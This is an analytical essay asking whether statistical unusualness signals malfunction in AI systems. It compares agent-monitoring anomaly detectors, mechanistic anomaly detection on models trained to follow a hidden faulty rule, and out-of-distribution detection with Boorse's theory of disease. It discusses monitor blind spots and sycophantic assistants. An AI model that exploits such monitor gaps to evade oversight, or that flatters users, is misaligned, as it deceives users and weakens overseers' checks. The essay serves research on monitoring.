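# Statistical abnormality as a criterion of malfunction in AI systems

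## What anomaly detectors measure and what "malfunction" means

An anomaly detector is a program that compares a case with other cases and flags it when the difference exceeds some limit. Foorthuis's *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) recounts that statisticians have studied outliers for about 250 years. For most of that time, they did so because extreme values interfere with inference. Outliers became important for detecting computer intruders and other unwanted conduct only at the end of the 1980s. Companies and researchers now run anomaly detectors on AI systems, and people often read a flag as a sign that something has gone wrong. How reliable that reading is depends on how being unusual relates to being bad, and the two are easy to confuse.

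Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, for example, which was in private preview in September 2026, monitors AI agents (here, language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools). *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that looks up a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, each time from a later starting point, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. The session may contain no errors and break no explicit policy, but the pattern of use is unusual. The service's first layer, a lightweight statistical scan of all traffic, therefore marks the session as an outlier and passes it on for closer examination.

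A person or another program must then decide whether anything is wrong. In Google's design, a second layer, built on a language model, does this. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, this layer gives a verdict on the threat, and the service as a whole exists to determine whether an agent is operating outside its intended boundaries. Whether an agent has crossed an intended boundary is a different question from how often it does something. The number of tool calls is the same whether the user is taking stock or copying the catalogue for a competitor.

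### The parts of a detector

Every detector starts from a reference set, the data that define what counts as usual. If the detector's builders also assume that the behaviour in this set is good, it is called a trusted set. Features, such as the number of tool calls in a session, turn each case into a list of numbers. A scoring rule combines these numbers into one anomaly score, which grows with distance from the reference set, and the detector flags cases whose score exceeds a cut-off. The builders choose the reference set, features, scoring rule and cut-off, and a case that looks ordinary on one set of features can look extreme on another.

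Cochrane, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly detection on streamed data*, built a detector of this sort and tested it on ship tracks off the United States. Their reference set held the tracks of vessels more than 100 metres long. They used a mathematical summary of each path's shape as the features, and scored each path by its distance from the reference tracks, adjusted for how much those tracks vary. To set a cut-off, they propose splitting the reference set randomly into two halves, measuring how far the cases in one half lie from the other half, and setting the limit so that only a small chosen share of those cases exceeds it.

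If the limit is set to flag 1% of the reference set, the detector will also flag about 1% of new cases from the same source, even when nothing is wrong. A service with 100,000 sessions a day would produce about 1,000 flags on a day with no faults. There is also no special reason to choose 1% or any other fixed share. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) points out that in practice the cut-off would have to depend on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed cases. That comparison can't be made from the data alone.

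Cochrane and colleagues treated the tracks of vessels 50 metres long or less as the "anomalies" their detector should find, although nothing is wrong with a small boat. The experiment tested whether the method could tell one group of ships from another, and it would have run the same way with the small boats as the reference set and the large ships as the anomalies.

### Input, output and internal processing

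Anomaly detectors for AI systems also differ in whether they compare inputs, outputs or internal processing. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The usual reason for checking, given in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), is that models can make overconfident predictions on such inputs. A detector can also compare outputs, as with the inventory agent, which received an ordinary request but made an unusual series of tool calls. For internal processing, it can compare activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output.

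A model can produce a normal output through an abnormal internal process, as the models that Mallen and colleagues trained show. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named a character called Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. In one set of questions, about whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule was to say yes if the city's longitude is greater than zero, meaning east of Greenwich. This rule gives the wrong answer for Sydney but the correct answer, "yes", for Tokyo. The model would also answer "yes" for Tokyo if the prompt named Alice, but it would reach that answer by a different route. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) looks for this kind of difference, flagging outputs whose internal causes differ from those that produced the same kind of output on the reference set.

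Many methods presented as tests of the input instead test the model's internal features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes this substitution at length.

### The Mahalanobis distance

A common anomaly score, and the one Mallen and colleagues used, is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a case lies from the average of the reference set, after allowing for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Its square is

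d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of features for the case, μ is the list of their averages over the reference set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair.

Suppose a company describes each agent session by two features, the number of tool calls and the number of words the agent writes, and rescales both so that the average is 0 and the variance 1. Suppose also that the two have a correlation of 0.8, since sessions with many calls usually involve a lot of writing. The formula then reduces to

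d² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

A session at (1, 1) is one standard deviation above average in both calls and words, and its squared distance is 0.4/0.36, or about 1.1. A session at (1, −1) is one standard deviation above average in calls and one below in words, and its squared distance is 3.6/0.36, or 10. A detector that checked each feature separately would score them the same. The session at (1, −1) has the larger distance because sessions with more calls usually have more words, and this one has fewer.

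If the reference data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the distance also indicates how improbable a case is. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), a paper on detecting odd sentences with the language model BERT, shows that the negative logarithm of a case's likelihood then increases linearly with its squared distance. In the example, about 57% of reference sessions would lie further out than (1, 1), and fewer than 1% would lie further out than (1, −1). A cut-off at the most extreme 1% therefore flags only the session at (1, −1).

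Neither number measures how good the session was. An agent that makes many calls and writes little may be stuck in a loop, or it may have done a long job and reported on it briefly. In the session at (1, 1), the agent may have sent a customer's records to the wrong person during a statistically ordinary exchange. The distance is also the same for opposite deviations from the mean. The points (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both have a squared distance of about 4.4, so if both features measured the quality of the work, an agent well above the usual standard would get the same score as one equally far below it.

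### Unusual and bad

A system malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so judging that it has malfunctioned requires a standard. The inventory agent met the standard set by the user's request, but it failed by the company's standard if the company has a rule against bulk copying of the catalogue. Whether the model that got Tokyo right by looking at longitude did well depends on whether the standard is a correct answer or a sound method. More data about how often such things happen would not settle which standard applies.

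The field uses "anomaly" inconsistently. Google Cloud's reference documentation defines a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that a session contains a "true anomaly", which could mean either that the session is unusual or that it is a problem. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec says the company is working on letting customers define what anomalies mean in their own business, partly through fixed rules. An anomaly in that sense is a breach of a guideline, and it could in principle occur in every session. Foorthuis uses the word more carefully and counts both desired and undesired observations as anomalies. It seems best to follow him and use "abnormal" to mean statistically unusual relative to a stated reference set, whether good or bad, and "malfunction" for the judgement that something is wrong.

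Distinguishing "anomaly" from "malfunction" gives four kinds of case. In the table, the standard is that the system should give true answers and carry out legitimate requests, and the reference set is the ordinary traffic of a deployed system.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | An assistant answers an everyday factual question correctly | An assistant agrees with a user's misconception |
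| **Unusual** | An agent pages through a whole catalogue for a user who is entitled to see it | An agent repeats a failing tool call without end |

Sycophancy is a real example of behavior that is both usual and bad. Mallen and colleagues remarked in 2023 that modern assistants tend to agree with the user's misconceptions, probably because their training relies heavily on human feedback. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) still listed sycophancy among the known biases of leading models. A reference set drawn from ordinary traffic will contain plenty of it.

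Two claims about the table should be kept separate. The definition claim is that to malfunction is to be abnormal. If that is right, the cells for unusual-and-good and usual-and-bad must be empty. A defender of the claim has to explain away any apparent example, by arguing that the comparison used the wrong reference set or features, or that the sycophantic answer is not really bad or the catalogue session not really good. A single example that cannot be explained away refutes the claim.

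The evidence claim, which is weaker, is that abnormality makes malfunction more probable. It allows cases in all four cells and implies only that malfunctions form a larger share of unusual cases than of usual ones, so one harmless catalogue session does not refute it. The claim would be false for a given detector and kind of fault if the fault were no more common among flagged cases than among the rest. This could easily happen with a fault that is already common in the reference set.

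### Counting hits and false alarms

Testing the evidence claim requires counts, because the claim is about proportions. Suppose reviewers judge 100 of 10,000 agent sessions to be bad by some agreed standard. The base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are bad, flagged or not, is then 1%. Suppose also that a detector flags 80 of the bad sessions and 5% of the good ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
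|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 80 out of 575, or about 14%. The evidence claim holds in this example, because a flag raises the probability that a session is bad from 1% to 14%. But about six out of seven flags are false alarms, so treating a flag as proof of malfunction would usually be a mistake.

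Johnston and colleagues' working hypothesis is that a model's use of a faulty rule, the behaviour they want to detect, appears inside the network as a statistical outlier. This is a hypothesis about recall, because it predicts that bad behaviour will look unusual. An operator who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is that the unusual behaviour is bad, which also depends on the base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions were bad, a detector with the same error rates would flag 800 bad sessions and 450 good ones, and its precision would rise to 64%.

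Researchers mostly report another figure, the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two bad sessions have anomaly scores of 9 and 4, and three good ones have 6, 3 and 1. The bad session has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a bad and a good session, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC requires no cut-off and does not depend on the base rate, which makes detectors easy to compare. But because it does not depend on the base rate, it can be excellent even when precision is poor. When the cases of interest are rare, measures built on precision and recall are more informative, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* notes.

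An AUROC also depends on what the experimenters count as positive. In the ship experiment, Cochrane and colleagues counted small boats as positives and reached 0.89. Johnston and colleagues counted a case as positive when the prompt called for the faulty rule, whether or not the rule led to a wrong answer. Using Mahalanobis distances on the activations of Mistral 7B, a small open language model, they got an average AUROC of 0.79 on questions where the faulty rule and the truth give different answers and 0.83 on questions where they give the same one. In the second group, the rule gives only correct answers, like the one about Tokyo, and the detector identified its use at least as well. Flagging those cases is correct if the aim is to detect the faulty rule, but would be a false alarm if the aim were to detect wrong answers.

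Four positions on how abnormality bears on malfunction are fairly well developed. Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory holds that disease is biological function below the level typical of the organism's reference class, which is a one-sided form of the definition claim. Researchers in OOD detection treat an unfamiliar input as a warning that the model's answer may be wrong. Proponents of MAD treat an unusual internal cause behind a familiar kind of output as a reason for suspicion. On the fourth view, malfunction is failure to meet a standard, so how often a behaviour occurs is not part of the definition, though it may help people find failures.

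## Disease as statistically subnormal function

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, defends a version of the definition claim for disease that a single harmless oddity does not refute. Anyone who rejects the claim should be able to answer this version. His biostatistical theory combines two ideas of normality that have different histories.

### Two senses of "normal"

When doctors call a heart normal, they usually mean that it works as it should, while statisticians use the word to mean typical. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) distinguishes the two senses and quotes a 1945 paper in which C. Daly King had already done so. King describes the normal as "that which functions in accordance with its design" and writes that the average "may be, and very often is, abnormal".

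Kabbach takes much of the history from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who dated the most common current meaning of "normal" to the 1820s. At first the word was mainly a medical term, and its opposite was "pathological" (a pairing now associated with the philosopher Georges Canguilhem). Its use then spread to people and their behaviour, and even to molecules and diplomatic relations. Hacking thought the word became indispensable because it let people be objective about human beings while still implying that whatever is normal is all right.

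Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer who turned to statistics, did the most to make the average look like an ideal. Astronomers averaged repeated measurements of a star and treated the scatter as error around one true value. Quetelet applied the same method to people. His "average man", which he described in 1835, combined the averages of all human attributes, moral as well as physical, and he regarded every departure from it as undesirable. The body mass index, once known as the Quetelet index, still follows this pattern, with "underweight" on one side of the middle and "overweight" on the other.

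The Mahalanobis distance treats the average in much the same way. But "average" can also mean mediocre, and then a large departure from it may be an achievement. Kabbach's example is perfect spelling, which is the correct way to spell even though hardly anyone manages it.

### A concept of disease without value judgements

*On the Distinction between Disease and Illness* (Boorse, 1975) also takes King's definition of the normal as a starting point. It argues against what Boorse called normativism, the view that calling a condition unhealthy at least partly condemns it. He thought that nearly all clinicians and philosophers accepted this view, and that it did the most harm in psychiatry. Judd Marmor, a psychiatrist, had said at a symposium that calling homosexuality the result of disturbed development only expressed disapproval of the outcome. If all diagnosis worked like that, whether someone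 has a disease would be a moral question that biology could not settle.

Boorse replied with cases from physical medicine in which disease and undesirability differ. Lacking Liszt's manual dexterity is undesirable, but no medical textbook lists it as a disease. Flat feet are a disease, but a man who has just been drafted may be very glad to have them. Biologists also study the diseases of sharks and fruit flies without assuming that healthy sharks are good for us, and it makes little sense to ask what is in the best interests of a plant such as a begonia.

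Boorse divided the everyday idea of disease into two concepts, disease and illness. Disease is a theoretical concept that applies to organisms of every species. An illness is a disease serious enough to incapacitate, which makes it undesirable for its bearer, entitles them to special treatment and excuses behaviour that others would normally criticize. Only the concept of illness involves value judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* calls theories of this kind naturalism, but its summary includes the judgement that a malfunction is bad in the concept of disease itself. That is closer to Jerome Wakefield's rival theory, which requires a disorder to be harmful. Boorse was still discussing Wakefield's theory almost fifty years later, in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024).

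Boorse's 1975 paper calls the idea that the norms of health are purely statistical an obvious but erroneous proposal, since unusual strength is not unhealthy and tooth decay is unhealthy despite being nearly universal. Boorse needed a standard that did not rest on values or on frequencies alone, so he used the biological concept of function.

### Goals, functions and the reference class

Boorse's theory starts with goals. An organism is goal-directed, in his sense, if it tends to adjust its behaviour to changes around it in ways that lead to a constant result. Goals form a hierarchy. Cells manufacture compounds, the compounds help muscles to contract, the muscles let a spider spin its web, and the web helps the spider to stay alive and breed. Biologists could put different goals at the top, such as the survival of the species or of the genes, and Boorse admits that the choice depends on their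 interests. He settles on the individual's survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks appear to do so.

A part's function is the contribution it typically makes to those goals. The heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is a function, because only the pumping typically helps the animal to survive. If a squirrel catches its tail in a crack and so avoids being hit by a car, protection against cars does not become a function of squirrels' tails, because a single lucky accident is not a typical contribution. Statistics therefore help to determine what a part is for, before any question of how well it works.

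"Typical" has to mean typical of some group, which Boorse calls the reference class. It is normally an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls between seven and nine. The species as a whole is too broad because bodies function differently at different ages and in different sexes. For example, an infant's skeleton grows, while an adult's does not. Where several forms of a trait are common, as with blood groups, Boorse counts them all as typical. Averaging over many specimens gives the "species design", a composite portrait of how an animal of that kind works, which possibly no individual animal matches in every respect.

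Health is then the readiness of every internal part to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency. The definition uses "readiness" because a haemophiliac whose family protects him from every injury still has a disease, since his blood could not clot if he were cut.

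"At least typical" means within or above a chosen central region of the population's distribution. If e is the efficiency with which someone's part performs a function, m is the average efficiency in the reference class, and c is the distance below average that still counts as normal, the part is diseased when

e < m − c

Boorse says that c can only be a convention. He does not think this matters much, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

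The formula sets no upper limit on function, so the exceptional heart of a long-distance runner is healthy. Boorse treats an overactive thyroid as functioning poorly rather than excessively, because the thyroid's function is to secrete the right amount of hormone for the body's current needs. Overactive and underactive glands both perform this function with below-average efficiency, although their hormone levels lie on opposite sides of the average.

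He later adds a clause, which he describes as more speculative, that also counts limitations on functional ability caused by environmental agents as diseases. They count even if everyone has them, as everyone in a polluted city might have irritated lungs. With this clause, the best-developed form of the definition claim no longer requires every disease to be statistically subnormal.

The theory fits a large part of what doctors call disease. Human bodies make insulin but do not make vitamin C, so an inability to make insulin is a disease and an inability to make vitamin C is not. People count as night-blind for seeing much worse in the dark than other people, not for seeing worse than a cat. The theory also separates cases that look the same from outside. Suppose that neither an ordinary man nor a strong man with Addison's disease can lift a certain weight. Only the man with Addison's disease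 has a part that works below the typical level, because his adrenal glands secrete too little hormone.

Boorse used this fit against his main opponent, H. Tristram Engelhardt, who held that what counts as disease depends on complex judgements about suffering and about the goals and appearance proper to human beings. Boorse argued that such a view can accommodate any list of diseases doctors might draw up, so it cannot predict or explain their actual list. This seems a fair point in favour of the biostatistical theory, though it shows only that the theory describes medical usage better than Engelhardt's account did.

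### Efficiency comes before statistics

To apply the theory, a physiologist must be able to say which of two hearts or thyroids is the more efficient. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, considers such comparisons the core of the theory and observes that Boorse wrote very little about them. He supplies a definition. Let a part belong to a system S that has a goal G, and let C and C′ be two sets of capacities that the part might have. Assume that the other parts are working adequately and that the environment is one in which the part makes a difference (complete darkness would be no test of an eye). Then C is more efficient than C′ if and only if

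P(S achieves G | C) > P(S achieves G | C′)

These probabilities concern what the part can do for its system, and they would be the same whether one kidney in the population had those capacities or all did.

Statistics are needed only afterwards, to determine how much efficiency is enough. Hausman distinguishes two ways of using them. One counts a fixed share of the population, at the bottom of the distribution, as diseased. The other, which he believes is what Boorse meant, uses the median to set an adequate level and counts functioning as diseased when it is much worse than that, however many people are affected. He proposed this reading in answer to Peter Schwartz, who had objected that a condition's prevalence seems irrelevant to whether it is pathological.

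The two rules can give very different results. Imagine 100 women of the same age, of whom 80 can walk ten kilometres and 20 can manage only a few hundred metres because of damaged hips. Under the first rule, if the lowest 5% count as diseased, 15 of the 20 women with damaged hips count as healthy. If surgeons then repair all the damaged hips, the five worst walkers still count as diseased. Under the second rule, 20 women are diseased before the operations and none afterwards. A detector whose cut-off flags a fixed share of its reference set, like the one for ship tracks, follows the first rule.

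Hausman also disagrees with Boorse about the definition claim, denying that the median defines what is healthy. Teeth with no decay are readily attainable, so they set the standard even in a population where few people have them. He suspects that the median level is almost always adequate, because natural selection tends to make the common form of an organ a good one when the environment is stable. But he calls it a "fortunate contingent fact" that thyroids typically work as they should. For Hausman, then, being typical is usually good evidence that an organ works properly, which is the evidence claim rather than the definition claim.

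Efficiency is hard to measure when the two goals, survival and reproduction, conflict. A trait may help an animal reproduce while shortening its life. Autzen (2019) argues in *Survival, reproduction and health* that hereditary breast and ovarian cancer syndrome does not count as a disorder if biologists use fitness to combine the two effects, and that it is unclear how they should combine them without it. Hausman had suggested assessing such traits separately for each goal and accepting that there may be no clear answer about which is healthier overall. That seems reasonable, but it means the theory does not always give an answer, even when all the biological facts are known.

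### The theory beside a detector

The table compares the biostatistical theory with a plain anomaly detector, meaning one that scores cases only by their distance from a reference set.

| Element | Boorse's theory of disease | Plain anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison group** | Organisms of the same species, sex and age group | The reference set that the builders chose |
| **Goal** | Survival and reproduction | None |
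| **Function** | A part's typical contribution to the goal | None |
| **Quantity compared** | How efficiently a part performs its function | Whatever features the builders chose |
| **Usual level** | The central region of the distribution of efficiency | The average of the features, with their usual variation |
| **Direction** | Only shortfalls count | Departures in every direction count |
| **Cut-off** | A conventional distance below the usual level | A chosen distance from the average, or a fixed share of the reference set |
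| **Result** | Disease or no disease | An anomaly score, and a flag beyond the cut-off |

The detector has a comparison group, a usual level and a cut-off, but no goal or function, so it provides no basis for judging a case better or worse.

In some cases, it makes little difference that a detector ignores whether a value is too high or too low. Hausman gives 46 to 120 micrograms per litre as the normal range for thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. If levels follow a bell curve and this range covers the middle 95% of people, the average is 83 and the standard deviation is about 19. A level of 26 for Jill and 140 for Jack would each be about three standard deviations from the average, so a detector would give both the same squared distance of about 9. It would flag them both, and a doctor would agree, since too little and too much thyroxine are both harmful.

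If the same detector receives measurements of how much blood people's hearts can pump during hard exercise, it will flag both a patient with heart failure, who is far below the average, and a champion runner who is equally far above it. Only the patient has a disease. A two-sided detector agrees with the biostatistical theory where efficiency is highest near the average and falls on both sides, as it does for thyroxine levels but not for pumping capacity. The measurements show how often each value occurs but not what it does for the body, so nobody could tell from them alone which kind of case it was. Even for thyroxine, the equal scores don't show whether Jack's gland or Jill's is working worse.

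Boorse considered and rejected a theory much closer to a plain detector, which defines disease as a departure from the body's typical structure. The theory draws on doctors' assumption that some abnormality of structure underlies every abnormality of function. Boorse objected that structural abnormality occurs in superior functioning as much as in inferior functioning, so the definition would count both as disease. A detector that compares a neural network's activations with those on a reference set has a similar limitation. It can find that the network is processing something unusually, but the unusual processing may be better than the usual kind.

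Anomaly detection amounts to a statistical theory of malfunction only if any sufficiently large departure from the typical counts as a malfunction. That theory is cruder than Boorse's, which also uses statistics to define what is wrong with a system. Boorse dismissed the cruder theory in 1975 while developing his own, so his work is not a precedent for it.

An engineer can supply the goal and the direction that the reference data lack. If the feature is the share of assigned tasks that an agent completes, and the detector flags only low values, the result is fairly similar to the biostatistical theory, with task completion as the goal.

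It is also unclear why the standard for a machine should be statistical. Boorse compares health with the mechanical condition of a 1965 Volkswagen, which is perfect when the car fully conforms to the designer's specifications. A high-performance carburettor might make it a better car but would not improve its mechanical condition. Biologists have no designer's specifications for organisms, so they infer the design from what is typical. A mechanic can check a car against its specifications, and could find every car defective if the factory had fitted the wrong part to all of them. Makers of AI systems have no such specifications for most of what happens inside a neural network, but they usually have some account of what the system is supposed to do.

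Hausman expects an ordinary human heart to be a good one because natural selection has worked on hearts for a very long time. Developers also select, since they train their models and discard versions that do badly. But training favours whatever the developers reward, which may differ from what they want, as it probably did when it produced sycophantic assistants. Being typical is therefore weaker evidence of working properly for an AI system than for an organ, regardless of how well a particular detector performs.

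### Anomalies in tissue samples

Some engineers reason as though the cruder theory were true. Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Pathology*, review more than 700 papers on software that analyses images of tissue, and suggest treating the field's central problem as anomaly detection. Ordinary image recognition distinguishes separate things, such as bears and aeroplanes, whereas the categories in pathology are often different states of one tissue, and the diseased states are extensions of the healthy one. If a model has a sufficient variety of healthy tissue, they write, "any anomalies must then be diseased".

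On this view, being abnormal is sufficient for being diseased, which is half of the definition claim. The argument depends on the words "sufficient variety". If the reference set contained every form that healthy tissue can take, anything outside it would be either diseased or not a proper sample of tissue. No real collection of slides is that complete, and a harmless variant missing from it would look like disease. So could an unfamiliar stain or a badly prepared slide. Hosseini and colleagues list staining, preparation artefacts and scanner types among the variations that a good dataset has to capture. Somebody must also have decided which slides were healthy before the detector could learn from them, using a standard of health from outside the detector.

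The survey offers the training of human pathologists as a model for this approach. Residents first learn what normal tissue looks like and then study diseased tissue. They can then flag a sample as anomalous and suggest possible diagnoses. But their diagnoses draw on what they learned from diseased tissue, so a detector trained only on healthy tissue lacks the basis for making them.

Hosseini and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a program's confidence in classifying tissue fell as the disease advanced, and they suggest that low confidence could serve as an anomaly score. If that pattern holds in other tissues and laboratories, it is a good reason to use such scores to choose which slides a pathologist examines first. It would also support the evidence claim for tissue samples, but it would be just as likely if disease were defined by organ failure rather than by rarity.

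## Unfamiliar inputs as a stand-in for model errors

Researchers in OOD detection rely on the evidence claim, since they expect a model to be wrong more often on unfamiliar inputs. Some state this very strongly. For example, *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for designing and comparing detectors, states that a network's answer to an OOD input is unreliable, "no matter its confidence".

The belief that unfamiliar inputs indicate model errors is attractive because a program can compare every input with the training data, while nobody can check every answer as a deployed model gives it.

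### The case for distrusting unfamiliar inputs

Developers normally measure a model's accuracy on test data from the same source as its training data. A model that scores 95% on this test data may do much worse on data from other sources.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) build on this fact in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Before a self-driving car or a medical robot goes into service, its developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Its claims hold only within the operational design domain, the conditions for which the developers designed the system, such as a maximum wind speed or amount of rain. Hodge and colleagues therefore propose using OOD detection to identify when the system leaves this domain. An alert can then call in a person or switch the system to a safe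 fallback.

An unfamiliar input can be a reason not to rely on a model even if the model would handle it correctly. If developers have tested a self-driving car only by day, they have no evidence that it drives safely at night, which is a good reason not to let it drive then. But a car that stops whenever the light is unfamiliar will be useless and sometimes dangerous, so it still matters how often unfamiliar inputs lead to errors.

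The review also describes errors that comparing inputs with the training data would not reveal. Its example is a program that reads traffic signs for a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn. The model may also have failed to learn a sign, even one with plenty of training examples, because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score. Hodge and colleagues count such a sign as out of distribution (OOD) with respect to the model. This stretches the term from inputs that are unlike the training data to inputs that the model handles badly. If everyone used it that way, OOD inputs would lead to errors by definition.

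They also want developers to set measurable requirements for detectors, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate. Their example requirement is for detecting OOD inputs, so a detector could meet it and still miss most of the model's errors.

### What the common scores measure

Most OOD detectors for image classifiers use numbers that the classifier computes anyway. Its last layer produces one number for each class, the logit, and a high logit favours that class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

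p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities. A detector based on MSP flags an input when even the most probable class has a low probability.

The energy score is, apart from its sign, the logarithm of the sum in the denominator:

log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier for aeroplanes, cats and trucks gives one photograph the logits 1, 5 and 1, and another the logits 6, 10 and 6. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is about 0.96 for both, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energy formula gives about 5 for the first photograph and 10 for the second. Since low values lead to a flag, an energy detector could flag the first photograph but not the second, while an MSP detector would treat them alike.

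Feature distance uses the activations just before the logits. The usual version is the Mahalanobis distance with a separate average for each class:

d²(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where h is the list of activations for the input x and μ_c is their average over the training images of class c. Taking the minimum means that the detector compares a picture with the nearest class. A typical cat should then get a low score even though it is nothing like the average of cats and trucks.

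| Score | Computed from | Meaning of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| **MSP** | Differences between logits | No label is clearly ahead of the others |
| **Energy** | Overall size of the logits | No label has a high logit |
| **Feature distance** | Activations before the logits | The activations are far from those typical of every training class |

None of these scores compares the input with the training inputs or measures whether the answer is right. A detector could therefore miss unfamiliar inputs, or correctly flag them while the model's errors occur on other inputs.

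### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested the stand-in directly. They argue that the purpose of monitoring a model is to reject its wrong answers, and that researchers adopted OOD detection as a substitute for that task. They call the task itself out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. If f(x) is the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) is the true answer, the scope of the model is

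D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect OMS monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The standard of malfunction is explicit, since the model fails whenever it gives the wrong label. Each model has its own scope. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs will make different mistakes and need different OMS monitors, but a perfect OOD detector would be the same for both.

Guérin and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which aims to find unfamiliar inputs, from out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, which aims to find inputs the model gets wrong. Researchers can evaluate any score, such as maximum softmax probability (MSP), on either task.

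The experiment simulated a perfect detector to exclude the weaknesses of real ones. Guérin and colleagues took three standard image collections and paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new classes, for which the classifier had no correct label. Three contained the usual images after they had been brightened, blurred or pixelated. The other three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations designed to make the classifier fail. Testing two network architectures on the resulting 27 datasets gave 54 tests. Since the experimenters knew which images were unfamiliar, they could calculate how well a detector would perform if it flagged exactly those.

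When the unfamiliar inputs came from new classes, every input that a perfect OOD detector flagged was an error (a precision of 1), because a classifier that knows only cats and dogs can't be right about a frog. But the detector accepted all ordinary images, including those the classifiers got wrong. Its median recall of errors was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of these tests. Under changed conditions and adversarial attacks, its recall was even lower, and it also rejected many correct answers.

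One of their examples shows why. A classifier trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object correctly classified 93.7% of the original pictures, and still classified 80.4% correctly when the experimenters brightened them by a factor of 2. The table shows how a perfect OOD detector would do on equal numbers of original and brightened pictures, calculated from their accuracy figures, if all the brightened ones count as OOD.

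| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened pictures | Recall of errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| **3** | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| **4** | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

Brightening the pictures by a factor of 2 raises the error rate from 6.3% to 19.6%, so the evidence claim is true at that factor. Yet four out of five flagged answers are correct, and the detector misses about a quarter of the errors. It would miss a larger share if fewer of the pictures were brightened.

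The example also leaves unclear where "out of distribution" (OOD) begins, since we can't tell from the pictures whether a factor of 2 is already too bright. Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is clear enough, but it applies to sets rather than single images, and it uses the model's errors to define unfamiliarity.

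Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors across the 54 tests, and the rankings changed depending on whether the detectors were scored on catching model errors or unfamiliar images. A method called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of training images and flags whatever falls outside, had the highest recall of errors but not of unfamiliar images. A developer who chooses the detector that scores best on an OOD benchmark may therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors.

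One of their classifiers misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the usual practice is to leave such images in the reference set. They found that limiting the set to correctly classified images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised its average recall of errors slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at about 0.68. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose cut-offs, adopts the OMS setting and also notes that training data often contain images the classifier gets wrong.

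### Whether the scores detect unfamiliarity

Guérin and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could build a perfect OOD detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, argues that the common methods cannot come close to perfect detection. A classifier learns whatever helps it tell its own classes apart, and it need not learn what would distinguish those classes from everything else.

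The paper illustrates this with a network trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. The experimenters then showed it dogs. Dogs probably share whatever features distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and their activations almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Feature distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. This is also a failure to detect errors, since any label the network gives a dog is wrong.

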